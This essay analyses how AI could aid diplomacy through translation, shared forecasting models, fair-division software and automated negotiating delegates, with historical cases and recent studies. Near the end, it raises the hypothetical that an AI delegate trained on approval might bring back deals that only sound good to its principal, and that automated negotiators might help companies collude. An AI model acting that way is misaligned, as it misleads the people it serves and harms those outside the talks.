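A correct translation does not always convey what the speaker meant. When a Japanese official answers a proposal with *kentō shimasu*, the accurate translation is "we will consider it", but the phrase is often a polite refusal. A language model learns such associations from its training texts, so it can add a note that the answer may be a no. If 70 of every 100 officials who used the phrase were refusing, a delegation that treated every such note as a refusal would wrongly abandon 30 of every 100 proposals. The note is useful as a reason to ask again in a different way. Replacing the phrase with "no" in the translation would be a serious error.

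Literal translation can also lose the warning in a set phrase. In September 1962 and December 1978 the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, used a formula that means roughly "don't say we didn't warn you", shortly before China's wars with India and Vietnam. In English this sounds like an ordinary taunt. The newspaper used the formula again in 2019, about exports of rare-earth metals, and no war followed. A model that lacks this history could miss the warning, but training on it could lead the model to give the phrase too much weight.

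Silence is a particular problem for machine translation because much of the software discards it. Systems that split speech at pauses treat a long silence as the end of a sentence and leave it out of the transcript. The silent negotiator may have been offended, thinking, waiting for the interpreter or showing respect for a serious offer. Andrew Moore, a former American diplomat who worked on the Iran nuclear talks, suggested in Foreign Policy's *How AI Could Revolutionize Diplomacy* that computer vision could help by detecting brief facial expressions in video of negotiations. But psychologists dispute how reliably faces reveal emotions even within one culture, and the software would present a wrong reading of a foreign minister's face as data.

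Models also have cultural biases. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models' answers to questions from international values surveys with the answers of people around the world. By default, the models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as a person from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's real answers for 71–81% of countries but did not help for the rest. Newer models may differ, but a ministry could cheaply repeat the test on whatever model it plans to use.

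At the Belfer Center's February session, Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO argued that language carries culture, so developers need to train models on many languages. Her example, in Digital Watch's summary, was Ubuntu, the southern African idea that people are who they are through other people. She worried that a model trained without such sources would seek to maximise individual welfare, which would affect its idea of a fair deal as well as its translations. Training on more languages should help, but a model can learn to write fluent Zulu from translated English texts while learning few Zulu ideas.

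Many languages have too little text and recorded speech for training models. In 2023 Robinson and colleagues found that ChatGPT did worse than a specialised translation system in 84% of the roughly 200 languages they tested, mostly those with little data. Today's models are much better, but the live results quoted above cover only major European languages, Chinese and Japanese. Aid negotiators and mediators often work in languages with less data, such as Amharic, where speech recognition is also most likely to fail on names, places and dialects, and where few people on the team could spot a mistake.

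### What interpreters object to

Interpreters point out that they can stop and ask a speaker what a phrase meant, and that a good interpreter notices when the two sides misunderstand each other. They are also accountable for their work. AIIC, the international association of conference interpreters, binds its members to strict secrecy, whereas a commercial translation service sends confidential speech to a company's servers. Moore hoped that machines would save the time spent on consecutive interpretation, in which the speaker pauses while the interpreter translates each passage, but many negotiators value those pauses as time to think.

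Supporters of the software can answer some of these objections. Interpreters also make mistakes, and simultaneous interpreting is so tiring that they usually take turns of about half an hour. Ministries can run some models on their own computers, and developers could program a system to ask for clarification when two meanings are about equally likely. Comparing the software with interpreters is also often unfair, because without software, a small delegation in a corridor at a large conference may have to use bad English or not talk at all.

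The accountability objection is harder to answer, and better software may strengthen it. At the February session Robyn Scott, who runs Apolitical, a company that trains public servants, warned of people "sleeping at the wheel" once a tool is right nearly every time. After three days of accurate machine translation, a delegation is unlikely to still be checking for errors such as a missing "not".

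These are also reasons for each side to keep its own interpreter. By custom, each interpreter usually translates their own leader's words, so each government controls how its message is worded in the other language. The other side's interpreter listens for errors, and afterwards both interpreters can tell their own side about a change of tone or a hesitation. If each interpreter misses 2% of serious errors, independently of the other, both will miss only 0.04%. Two delegations that rely on the same AI model lose most of that protection, because the model will tend to make the same mistake for both. Even if a shared translator were perfectly neutral, each side would still wonder who had configured it.

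### What delegations can use now

Machine translation of documents is good enough for reading foreign newspapers, statements and submissions, and for producing first drafts that a professional then revises. Live captions in major languages are good enough for following a public speech or plenary session, if staff check anything important against the recording or official text. Software can also help interpreters by displaying numbers, names and glossary terms as a speaker says them.

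A tool that compares clauses across language versions could be built from existing parts. It can be useful without being fully reliable because a lawyer examines every flag. However, it can miss differences, so it should supplement the existing legal review of each language version. Notes on politeness and set phrases should appear next to the translation as questions for a country specialist. No test described here would justify letting a machine interpret alone in a ceasefire negotiation, especially in a language with little data.

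A ministry could gather better evidence cheaply by running a translation system silently in the interpreters' booth during routine meetings. Staff would then check the recording wherever the machine and the interpreter disagreed about a number, a negation or an obligation, and decide which was right. A few months of this would produce error rates for both the machine and the interpreters on the ministry's own subjects, speakers and languages.

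## Shared models and forecasts of the facts

Two delegations that understand each other can still disagree about questions that affect a deal, such as how much a mine will earn, how far pollution will drift, or who would win a war. If they argue about these questions while they bargain, each has a reason to defend the estimate that favours it. A shared model is a set of calculations that both sides accept for working out the consequences of any proposal. They still have to divide the gains, but they can bargain over that directly instead of through arguments about facts.

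### Finding the assumption that matters

Suppose governments are negotiating a royalty on seabed mining. They agree that a mine needs $432 million a year in revenue to cover its costs and give its owners an acceptable return. The mining company's government expects the mine to earn $450 million a year, so it says the company can pay at most 4% of revenue. Poorer countries, which would share the royalties, expect $480 million and ask for 10%. Both sides have proposed the highest royalty they think the mine can pay, so the gap comes entirely from the $30 million difference between their revenue forecasts, even though it looks like a dispute about fairness.

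To find this out, the two sides first agree on the model's structure, meaning which quantities it includes and how each affects the others, and on as much of the data as they can. Each side then runs its own cases, and they compare results by changing one assumption at a time to see which change turns 4% into 10%. After that they can negotiate over a narrow question about metal prices. They might split the difference, or let the royalty rise and fall with the price so that they need not agree on a forecast. They may still disagree about whether the poorer countries should take everything above the company's minimum, which is a conflict of interests that a model cannot resolve.

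Experts often fail to make this comparison. *The Role of Scientific and Technical Experts in Environmental Mediation* (Tohn, 1986) describes two groups of scientists who used the same formula to estimate yearly cancers from American nuclear power programmes, but whose estimates differed about a thousandfold. One group used the radiation dose that the rules permitted, and the other used the average dose people actually received.

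The model also has to calculate the outcomes each side cares about. In American talks on fines for engine makers that missed emission limits, the government's first model showed only how many manufacturers would fail to comply, which was the environmental groups' concern. The manufacturers wanted to know whether the fines would ruin them. A new spreadsheet calculated both. By the end of the final session, the parties had tried more than 30 formulas and agreed on one.

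### The ocean mining model

The United Nations conference on the Law of the Sea, which began in 1973 with delegates from 150 countries, had settled about 90% of its disputed issues by 1978. Two of the remaining issues were what mining companies would pay to the international community and how to finance the organisation that would manage seabed mining. Tommy Koh, Singapore's ambassador, chaired the group on finance. His experts found they could not proceed without common assumptions, so they chose a cost model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under J. D. Nyhart had already built.

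The model described a hypothetical mining operation from prospecting to processing, using more than 150 estimates. A user could change a royalty or an engineering cost and see how the company's rate of return changed.

Delegates' trust in this model is surprising, since the team was American and had money from the US Department of Commerce, and the United States wanted its own companies to mine. Tohn gives three reasons for their trust, all taken from James Sebenius's history of the talks. First, the team had not built the model for the conference, and its report barely mentioned the talks. Second, academics, technical staff from the big mining consortia and US government scientists had already criticised the model at two professional conferences, and the team had revised it. Third, neither rich nor poorer countries liked its first result, a baseline return of 18%. This contradicted the rich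 countries' claim that miners could not afford the proposed payments, but it also suggested that poorer countries would not get the vast revenues they hoped for. The reviewers came largely from the side that would do the mining, so I suspect the unwelcome result did more than the reviews to persuade poorer countries to trust the model.

The MIT team explained the model at an informal seminar, sponsored by Quakers and Methodists and held on neutral ground. Norway's delegate suggested running his own proposal, and the team constructed economic conditions under which it would produce returns that Norway would find unacceptable. India's delegate then asked about his proposal, which did at least as badly. Both delegates revised their proposals, and neither had to give way to an opponent. *The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) describes this as a general use of models, in which adversaries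 can be "convinced" to leave an entrenched position without "conceding" it.

Koh kept arranging meetings with the team and then offered a compromise. India and the European Economic Community complained about it for opposite reasons, but its main elements survived the 1979 and 1980 sessions.

The model did not bring the United States into the treaty. The conference adopted the text on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, and Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982) attributes the American vote against it to a hard line on commercial mining rights. According to Tohn, the financial terms were not the obstacle. Sebenius warned in the same year that models may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash. Governments dropped the treaty's detailed payment terms anyway in 1994, in an agreement meant to win over the rich countries. Tohn concedes that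 nobody can know whether the delegates would have agreed without the model, and her account rests mainly on Sebenius, who had worked for the American delegation.

### The sulphur protocol

Sulphur dioxide from power stations falls as acid rain, often in another country. According to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*, governments took their first joint step against acid rain in 1985, when they agreed on a uniform 30% cut without using an integrated model. Hordijk and Amann (2007) recall in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* that negotiators planned a uniform 60% cut for the next treaty.

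Cutting every country's emissions by the same percentage looks fair but can waste money. Suppose two countries each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year. The first can cut a tonne for €200, and its sulphur falls on granite soils that cannot neutralise acid. The second pays €1,000 a tonne, and its sulphur falls on limestone soils that can neutralise it. A 60% cut in both countries costs €72 million and keeps 60,000 tonnes off the granite soils. An 80% cut in the first country alone costs €16 million and keeps 80,000 tonnes off them. But the first country then pays €16 million instead of €12 million, while the second pays nothing.

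The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), in Austria, began building a model called RAINS in 1983 to compare possible cuts in countries' air pollution. It links each country's emissions and the cost of reducing them to the pollution's path through the air and the damage where it lands. A user can enter a set of national cuts to see the resulting damage, or enter a limit on damage and have the software search for the cheapest cuts that meet it. RAINS measures damage against a *critical load*, the amount of acid that an ecosystem can take each year without long-term harm.

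In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA for a range of scenarios. In one, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical load fell from 30% in 1990 to 7%. With minor changes, that scenario became the basis of the protocol that 33 governments agreed in Oslo in 1994. Hordijk and Amann estimate the saving over a uniform cut at several billion euros a year. Both led work on the model, so they are not neutral judges of it, but *Use of Scientific Inputs for Environmental Policy-Making* (1995), from the European Commission's research centre, also describes the model's use in the talks.

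RAINS had a clearer effect on the terms of the deal than on air pollution. Europe's sulphur emissions fell by more than 60% in twenty years, but part of that drop came from new energy sources and the collapse of heavy industry in Eastern Europe. Governments still had to decide whether to accept unequal cuts, which can put a country's industry at a disadvantage.

Delegations had better grounds for trusting RAINS than for trusting the mining model. Scientific organisations in both East and West funded IIASA, and its researchers came from many countries. IIASA reviewed the input data with governments in bilateral sessions, and officials could learn to run the model in a few hours. According to IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, scientific bodies inside the convention also built trust by keeping scientists and policymakers in constant contact. The British environment department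 later helped pay for *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe*, a study of the model's uncertainties by Suutari, Amann and colleagues. IIASA still prepares regular reports for the negotiations, using a successor to RAINS.

### Rival models

Negotiators can adopt an existing model, as Koh's group did, or build one together. Nyhart, who had led the MIT team, and Dauer compare the two approaches theoretically in *A Preliminary Analysis of the Uses of Scientific Models in Dispute Prevention* (1986). They acknowledge that choosing a ready-made model also means choosing which parts of the dispute count, and that parties who did not help build it may feel less bound by the result. But a ready-made model can serve a conference with too many parties to build one jointly, and its analysis gives negotiators a reason to offer people at home.

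AI should make both approaches easier to use. The mining model ran on a mainframe with its designers on hand, whereas a language model can now draft a simple spreadsheet model from a written description and explain its assumptions to a delegate who is not an engineer. That would help small delegations run their own cases, but it would also make it easy for every delegation to arrive with its own model.

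This has already happened without AI at the International Seabed Authority, which now regulates mining under the treaty. By 2019 its members were looking at African, Chinese, German and MIT models of the same industry. According to DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019), the African model assumed a cobalt price almost 30% above the next highest, apparently because of a price spike the summer before. It showed a 27% return for miners even with a 4% royalty in the later years. The Chinese model supported a royalty of no more than 2%. The MIT model also calculated royalties at a different point between the seabed and the finished metal.

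A high price forecast made during a spike may be an honest mistake or a number picked for advantage, and outsiders can rarely tell which. DSM Observer does not accuse anyone of picking numbers for advantage. MIT workshop slides (2022) listed historical averages, expert forecasts and current prices as possible sources. There is a case for each, so a delegation that wants a high royalty can argue for whichever is highest that year. The parties would do better to choose a price source before they know which royalty it supports.

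Other slides by MIT (2022) show the limits of modelling, since any of the proposed payment systems could meet the desired objectives and states still had to decide how much revenue they wanted and how much profit to leave the miners. Under the International Seabed Authority's *Equalization Measure Briefing Note* (2023), one working group was to recommend both the model's cost and revenue assumptions and a target tax rate, with 43% as an example. That arrangement gives members a reason to adjust the assumptions until they reach the rate they want. *Financial Payment System for Deep Sea Mining of Polymetallic Nodules* (Roth, Kirchain and Moore, 2023) was still setting out payment options for the members in November 2023, 45 years after Koh's experts took up the first MIT model.

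### AI forecasters

RAINS worked because scientists understood the chemistry and the costs well enough to model them. Rivals also disagree about things nobody can calculate this way, such as whether sanctions will last or how a war would go. Forethought suggests that AI forecasters could "help to align expectations between parties" if they were sufficiently trusted and had strong general track records. The track record would come from thousands of ordinary questions, and the rivals would then consult the forecaster on the one they dispute.

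Such a forecast could make a deal possible in the earlier example, where A put its chance of winning a war at 0.6 and B put A's chance at 0.3. If the forecast raised B's estimate to 0.4, B would concede up to 0.55 to avoid war, and A would accept anything above 0.50. The two sides could then make a deal even though their estimates still differed. But B will change its estimate only if it thinks the forecaster may know better. If B's estimate is based on a secret weapon, B should ignore a forecast made without that information.

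The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with people in an ongoing test called ForecastBench. The questions come from prediction markets and from regularly updated data on topics such as prices, the economy and armed conflict, and nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. The score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In October 2025, after the institute adjusted for question difficulty, the best language model scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, scored 0.081. The best models already scored better than the general public. Extending the trend, the institute expected them to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

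Even a model that matched superforecasters would have done so on questions with many precedents and quick answers, while a crisis between nuclear powers has few precedents. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 crises a 1% chance of ending in war, another gives each 5%, and none ends in war. That outcome is only about 2.3 times as likely if the first forecaster is right as if the second is. This is weak evidence, yet the difference between 1% and 5% could decide whether a government gives up territory. A forecast of what will happen if talks fail is even harder to check, because it can be tested only if they do fail.

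80,000 Hours also hopes for AI fact-checkers that are more reliable and impartial than people. Rivals could probably use these sooner, at least for claims about the present, because both sides can trace a checked claim to its evidence.

### Whose forecaster

IIASA belonged to neither side of the Cold War, but the strongest AI models come from a few companies, mostly American or Chinese. A government in a dispute with either country will wonder whether the developers built in a bias. Two rivals could each choose a model, put the same question to both and use only the answers that agree. But the models may have learned from many of the same texts, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

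A language model's forecast is also harder to inspect. Governments could check the RAINS data figure by figure, but nobody can trace a language model's forecast that way, and the reasons the model gives may not be what determined the forecast. One way around this is for the AI system to suggest inputs for a small open model, so that delegates can dispute each input separately.

### Facts a government prefers to leave vague

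Some governments do not want an agreed answer. The American letter that ended the Hainan standoff worked because nobody had to settle whether it was an apology. A government that tells its public it is winning a war would struggle to endorse a forecast that it will lose, even if its generals believe the forecast. Endorsing it might also frighten off the government's allies. Tohn notes that parties sometimes raise technical issues to mask other concerns. When they do, they respond to an agreed answer by looking for a new objection.

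Parties can also agree on the figures but disagree about how to present them. Before the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, supporters of testing described the harm from fallout as a tiny increase in each person's risk of cancer. Critics used the same information to estimate a very large number of extra deaths worldwide. An added risk of one in 100,000, for example, would mean 30,000 deaths among three billion people.

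Privacy makes unwelcome results easier to accept. Delegates at the Law of the Sea talks were able to test an idea on the model without having to defend it afterwards. Two governments could likewise show a joint forecast to their negotiators without publishing it.

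## Tools that search for settlements better for both sides

Governments that agree on the facts still have to find a deal. The acid-rain model RAINS could search for one because it measured every government's costs in the same currency. Most disputes have no common unit. For example, one government may care most about a border and the other about a port. Software can still search for a deal if each side tells it how much each issue matters. It scores possible packages for both sides, then looks for and proposes one on the Pareto frontier, where neither side can do better without the other doing worse.

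### Turning priorities into points

In a simple version, states A and B dispute a border, a port and a set of sanctions. Each privately divides 100 points among the issues according to how much it wants to get its way on each.

| Issue | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Border | 50 | 20 |
| Port | 20 | 50 |
| Sanctions | 30 | 30 |

Officials need a way to turn their priorities into points. New York University's *Adjusted Winner*, a guide to a method described below, suggests ranking the issues and then comparing each with the next on the list. If the first issue matters twice as much as the second, and the second matters one and a half times as much as the third, the ratio is 6:3:2, or about 55, 27 and 18 points. Officials can then check the points by asking whether they would rather get their way on the first issue or on the other two together. At 55 points, they should slightly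 prefer the first, and if they prefer the other two, the points are wrong.

Before anyone assigns points, the sides have to agree on what winning an issue means. For side A, winning the border could mean getting the line it claims or the line its troops now hold. New York University expects hard bargaining at this stage, because no mechanical procedure can settle it. The issues also have to be separate enough that winning one does not change the value of another, or their points cannot be added together.

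The result also depends on how the parties divide the dispute into issues. If A and B treat the border and the port as a single issue called territory, both give it 70 points and give sanctions 30. Their priorities then look identical, so the software finds nothing to trade. *Fair Division, Adjusted Winner Procedure (AW), and the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* (Massoud, 2000) uses a survey to propose a settlement of the final-status issues, and one set of its results depends on treating security and borders as separate issues.

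If each of three issues goes entirely to one side, there are eight packages to score. Giving A the border and the port, and B its way on sanctions, is worth 70 points to A and 30 to B. Giving A the border and its way on sanctions, and B the port, is worth 80 to A and 50 to B, which is better for both. Comparing all the packages this way eliminates four of the eight. It also eliminates the compromise of splitting every issue in half, which gives each side 50.

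A computer could score billions of packages this way, but it does not need to if the issues are separate, because giving each issue to the side that put more points on it produces the largest combined total.

### Adjusted Winner

The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor based a procedure called Adjusted Winner on this idea. Their patent, *Computer-based method for the fair division of ownership of goods* (Brams and Taylor, 1999), covers issues in a dispute as well as property.

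In the example, A put more points on the border and B put more on the port, so A wins the border, B wins the port, and each has 50 points. Both put 30 points on sanctions. If A gets a share *s* of what it wants on sanctions, A's total is 50 + 30*s* and B's is 50 + 30(1 − *s*). These are equal when *s* is one half, so each side gains another 15 points and finishes with 65.

Usually one side is ahead after the first step, and it hands over issues until the totals are equal. It starts with the issue where the ratio of its points to the other side's is smallest, because it then loses the fewest points for each point the other side gains. If necessary, it transfers only part of the last issue, so the parties never have to split more than one.

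New York University applies the procedure to the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, using points published by Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision analyst. The United States put more points than Panama on four issues, including its defence rights and its right to use the canal, and winning those issues gave it 64 points. Panama put more on five, including compensation and how long the treaty would last, which gave it 53. Both put 15 on land and water. Panama gets 13 of its 15 points on that issue and the United States gets 2, which brings each side to 66.

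It is unclear how to draw two-fifteenths of a position on land and water on a map. Nobody knows beforehand which issue the procedure will split, so the parties need to be willing to split any of them. New York University suggests that a mediator announce the size of the split without revealing who gets the larger part, so that both sides have a reason to define the shares fairly. Sun and Talmon have extended the procedure so that parties can sell some items and share the proceeds instead of splitting the items themselves. This would work for a disputed mine but not for a holy site.

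Brams and Togman (1996), in *Camp David*, had already applied the procedure to the six issues that divided Egypt and Israel in the 1978 peace negotiations. They explain that if both sides report their points honestly, the procedure guarantees that no other settlement is better for both, that each side gets at least 50 of its own points and so would not swap places with the other, and that both get the same number of points. According to MIT OpenCourseWare teaching notes, no known procedure has all three properties and also gives people a reason to be honest.

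Brams and Togman found that the Adjusted Winner procedure would have produced a settlement much like the one the two countries signed. They conclude that the governments could probably have reached it faster and with less of a crisis atmosphere. This is weak evidence for the procedure, because the researchers assigned the points themselves and already knew the outcome. It also concerns speed more than quality, as Pacific Standard quotes Brams as saying that the final outcome "would not have differed much". According to *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015), people have used the procedure to settle divorces, but in politics they have used it to analyse disputes.

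### Which deal on the frontier

Adjusted Winner gives both sides the same number of points, but there are other ways to choose among efficient deals. The table shows three deals, with each side's gain over its threat point. None of the three is better for both sides than any other.

| Deal | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 600 | 10 |
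| 2 | 40 | 25 | 65 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 3 | 28 | 27 | 55 | 756 | 27 |

A rule that maximises the total gain picks deal 1. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the gains, picks deal 2, and a rule that makes the gains as equal as possible picks deal 3.

Maximising the total makes sense if A can compensate B out of its larger gain. Without compensation, B has little reason to choose deal 1 over the others. This rule and the equal-gains rule also assume that one of A's points is worth the same as one of B's, which the 100-point budget builds in without justification. If A's scores were halved, its gains would be 30, 20 and 14, and both rules would switch to deal 2. The Nash solution picks deal 2 on either scale, because halving A's gains halves every product.

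A proposal that ignores threat points can be useless, though many people would call it unfair that the Nash solution favours the side with the better one. In the border and port example, suppose A expects the equivalent of 70 points if talks fail, and B expects 40. A will reject the 65 points that Adjusted Winner gives it. A deal that gives A the border and its way on sanctions, and gives B the port, is worth 80 points to A and 50 to B, so each gains 10. Both the Nash rule and the equal-gains rule choose this deal. To find it, the software needs information about what each side expects if talks fail, which governments are especially reluctant to reveal.

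Some governments may agree only to rank the issues. In *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, Brams, Edelman and Fishburn (2003) compare rules for dividing items based on rankings alone, when nobody can split items or pay compensation. One rule maximises a measure of total welfare, and another puts the worst-off person first. Since each rule favours somebody, the parties would do better to choose one before they know which deal it would produce.

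### Improving a draft without revealing priorities

Governments can also look for joint gains after they have a deal. In 1985 Raiffa proposed the *post-settlement settlement*, in which the parties sign an agreement, then let a mediator who has learned their priorities suggest a better one. If either side refuses it, the signed agreement stands. A and B could sign the compromise that splits every issue in half, worth 50 points each, and then consider the one worth 65.

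The signed deal stays in force if further talks fail, so neither side risks losing it by looking for improvements. But a government that expects a second round may hold back concessions in the first. Leaders who have just defended a treaty in parliament may also be unwilling to reopen it.

Under the *single negotiating text* method, a mediator writes a complete draft and asks each side only what is wrong with it. The mediator revises the draft in repeated rounds until no further change helps, then asks both sides for a yes or no. The mediator learns what each side cares about from its objections, and neither side has to state its minimum or accept the other's proposal. The American team worked this way at Camp David. A Brookings book on the summit (2016) reprints the team's first proposal, dated 10 September 1978, along with Carter's own first draft on the Sinai and the accords signed a week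 later. Roger Fisher and William Ury, who popularised the method in *Getting to Yes*, put the number of drafts at about 23.

In 2003 Mark Klein of MIT and colleagues automated the method for contracts with 100 linked yes-or-no clauses, which allow about 10<sup>30</sup> different contracts. A mediating program changes one clause of the current draft at random, and software for each side votes on the change without revealing that side's scores. If both accept, the new version becomes the draft.

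A search that changes one clause at a time can miss a better deal when the value of one clause depends on another. Suppose the current ceasefire draft is worth 40 points to each side. Adding only a demilitarised zone would make it worth 35 to A and 48 to B, and adding only monitors would make it worth 46 to A and 36 to B. Adding both would make it worth 55 to each. If each side rejects any change that makes it worse off, A rejects the zone and B rejects the monitors, so they never reach the better deal.

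Klein and colleagues had the voting software accept some losses early on and become stricter over time, a technique known as simulated annealing. When both sides did this, they came close to the highest attainable combined benefit. When only one side did, the other gained at its expense, so each side had an incentive to refuse losses. The tests used programs with invented preferences. The method requires votes on hundreds of drafts, which an AI delegate could cast but no minister would.

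### Reading priorities from conversation

All these methods need people to translate their wishes into points or votes, and a language model can do some of that work. If a negotiator keeps returning to fishing rights while giving ground on tariffs, the model can estimate that fishing rights matter more to that side than tariffs do. It can also turn a package back into language. For example, if a package grants one side half of the sanctions issue, the model can draft that half as a list of measures to lift, with dates.

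Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, tested a version of this with 32 people. Each played a tenant negotiating a lease with GPT-4 as the landlord, over one, three, five or seven issues with seven options each. Neither side could see the other's payoffs. Without help, the tenants' payoffs held steady up to three issues and then fell sharply.

The researchers then gave the tenants a display of where agreement seemed likely. A second copy of GPT-4 read the conversation and extracted the offers. A statistical formula treated all options as equally acceptable to the landlord at first, then gave more weight to those the landlord proposed and to similar options. The display highlighted likely options that were also good for the tenant. It used only information the tenant already had.

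Seven-issue deals were on average 12.4 payoff units closer to the Pareto frontier with the display than without it. The improvement was 5.5 units with three issues and almost nothing with one. Every participant negotiated without the display first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The experiment also used issues on which both sides could gain and gave them equal weight, which makes trades easier to find than in most diplomacy.

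### How well language models find joint gains

A harder test is to let language models represent both sides. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiations over shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rentals. The same model played the buyers and the sellers. Each agent had its own values for terms such as delivery speed or lease length, and was told to keep them secret. The agents had up to 20 rounds to agree on a price and terms.

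Changing the price only moves money from one side to the other, so the agents could create value only through the other terms. For example, if a longer lease is worth 60 to a landlord and costs a tenant 20, both can gain by agreeing to it and lowering the rent.

Liu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The models ran out of time in only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations, but their deals captured on average just 57–67% of the available value. No model produced deals that were both close to the frontier and reasonably fair more than 8.9% of the time. The fairness test was not strict, since a deal that captured all the value could pass with a split as uneven as about 72 to 28.

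Efficient agreements also weren't always fair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the frontier most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, but many of those were lopsided. GPT-5.4 came close in only 14.5%, yet about as large a share of its agreements were both efficient and fair.

Given both sides' true values, a simple formula finds the best deal in these negotiations because the values are added together. The agents did not know these values and did little to learn them. They settled within three to seven rounds on average, although they had 20. Markets with several buyers or sellers were harder, and the average score fell from 36.4 to 30.7 out of 100. Commercial bargains are a loose guide to diplomacy, but a treaty conference would probably be harder still because its issues are linked and its parties are more suspicious.

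A language model may not propose the deal that everyone would accept, even when it has full information about everyone's payoffs. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), one language model played three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group. One requested a plan, another chose a single plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. In the main experiments, if any representative voted "no", each group received a fallback payoff.

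In one game the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second group's representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first group's representative instead proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71, the second voted against it, and everyone got the fallback. Another plan on the menu, worth 57, 47 and 50, would have given the first group more than the requested plan and still left every group better off than the fallback.

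Ali ran 60 such games with Qwen3-Next-80B, an openly available model. In each game, two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, request and reminder that the plan needed three votes. One copy also received the number of groups that would gain under each plan. A deal that benefited everyone ended 6 of the 60 games without that count and 31 with it, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5). The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone and vetoed all 83 that would have harmed one group.

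The count improved the result from very poor to mediocre. Two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered such a plan half the time. In all 60 games, the representative making the request asked for a plan that benefited everyone, so a proposer that adopted the request would have offered one every time.

In an earlier experiment, Ali had GPT-4.1 play 12 games of conflict under two voting rules, each with two ways of sharing messages. Under majority voting, 15 of 24 proposals passed, all at one group's expense, while under unanimity, two passed, and both benefited everyone. Many treaty conferences decide by consensus, which protects a minority in the same way but leads to deadlock if nobody proposes a better package. The games had known payoffs, a short menu of options and the same model in every role. Ali did not test the count under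 majority voting or when payoffs are secret.

Both studies suggest leaving the search to ordinary software. A language model could turn statements into estimated points, which officials would correct. An ordinary program could then list the packages that leave every party above its fallback, and the language model could draft the chosen one. A delegation can already do a one-sided version of this with its own points and its best guess at the other side's, though the accuracy of that guess limits the quality of the results.

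### Delegates that negotiate through a neutral system

In Forethought's automated negotiation, a neutral AI mediator hears from each side in confidence before searching for deals, so it doesn't have to guess what they want. Each party's delegate prepares by reading the party's documents, asking about the points it is least sure of, and working out a strategy. After the talks, the delegate returns with a proposal and explains why getting more would be difficult.

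The delegate also consults its principal during the talks when a question is important and it is unsure of the answer. In ceasefire talks, a government might let its delegate bargain over the opening hours of a crossing but require it to ask before offering to give up a village. The threshold for asking is difficult to set. If it is too low, officials have to answer hundreds of questions, and if it is too high, the delegate may reveal, without authorisation, a willingness to concede.

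According to Forethought, making a delegate serve its principal's real interests is an unsolved problem. A delegate trained on its principal's approval might learn to bring back deals that only sound good. A business owner would find out when the money failed to arrive, but a foreign ministry might not discover for years that a border clause was badly chosen. The delegate also has to be told whose interests it serves, and a government rarely has one set of priorities.

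### What points leave out

A and B could give points to the port because each would accept something else in its place, but people do not treat every issue that way. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Camp David II* (2000) explains that Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, could return the Sinai to Egypt because it was not sacred to him, unlike the West Bank, which is Judea and Samaria, part of the historic Land of Israel. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported experiments in which Israeli settlers and Palestinians who considered an issue sacred reacted more angrily to a compromise when it came with money.

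A tool that treated sacred land as an issue worth 60 points might therefore propose a payment that ruins the talks. It would do better to fix the terms on such issues in advance and search only among packages that keep those terms. This leaves fewer possible trades, and a government might call an issue sacred just to avoid conceding it.

When a country's public is divided, a settlement can score well for its government but badly for a faction that could block it. Suppose A's government is a coalition of two equal parties. One gives the border 80 points and the port and sanctions 10 each, and the other gives them 20, 50 and 30. Their average is 50, 30 and 20. With B's points unchanged, Adjusted Winner gives A the border and 60% of its position on sanctions, and each government scores 62. But the first partner gets 86 of its own points and the second only 38. If the second partner can bring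 down the government, the deal may never be ratified.

Software could score each faction within each side separately and treat any faction whose consent is necessary as another party. This may show that no package satisfies everyone, which leaders would want to know before signing. They could still try to satisfy supporters in other ways. The International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, describes how moves to placate angry constituents under the interim Israeli–Palestinian agreements alienated the other side and made a final deal harder.

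A package can also be better for everyone at the table because it harms someone outside the talks. The deal worth 65 points to A and 65 to B might cut off the trade of a third country that depends on the disputed port, without changing either score. Forethought warns that automated negotiation could help companies collude against the rest of society. A group outside the talks is in a weaker position than the losing group in Ali's games because it has no vote under any rule.

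Egypt and Israel negotiated about the Palestinians at Camp David without any Palestinian representatives present. According to the Cairo Review's *Half Right and Still Waiting*, one of the summit's two papers set out principles on the Palestinian issue as a basis for talks in the following months. Those principles ended up shaping the next forty years of Israeli–Palestinian peace efforts. In their analysis, Brams and Togman treat Palestinian rights as one of six issues, valued by how much Egypt and Israel were each willing to give up for them.

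## AI mediators between the parties

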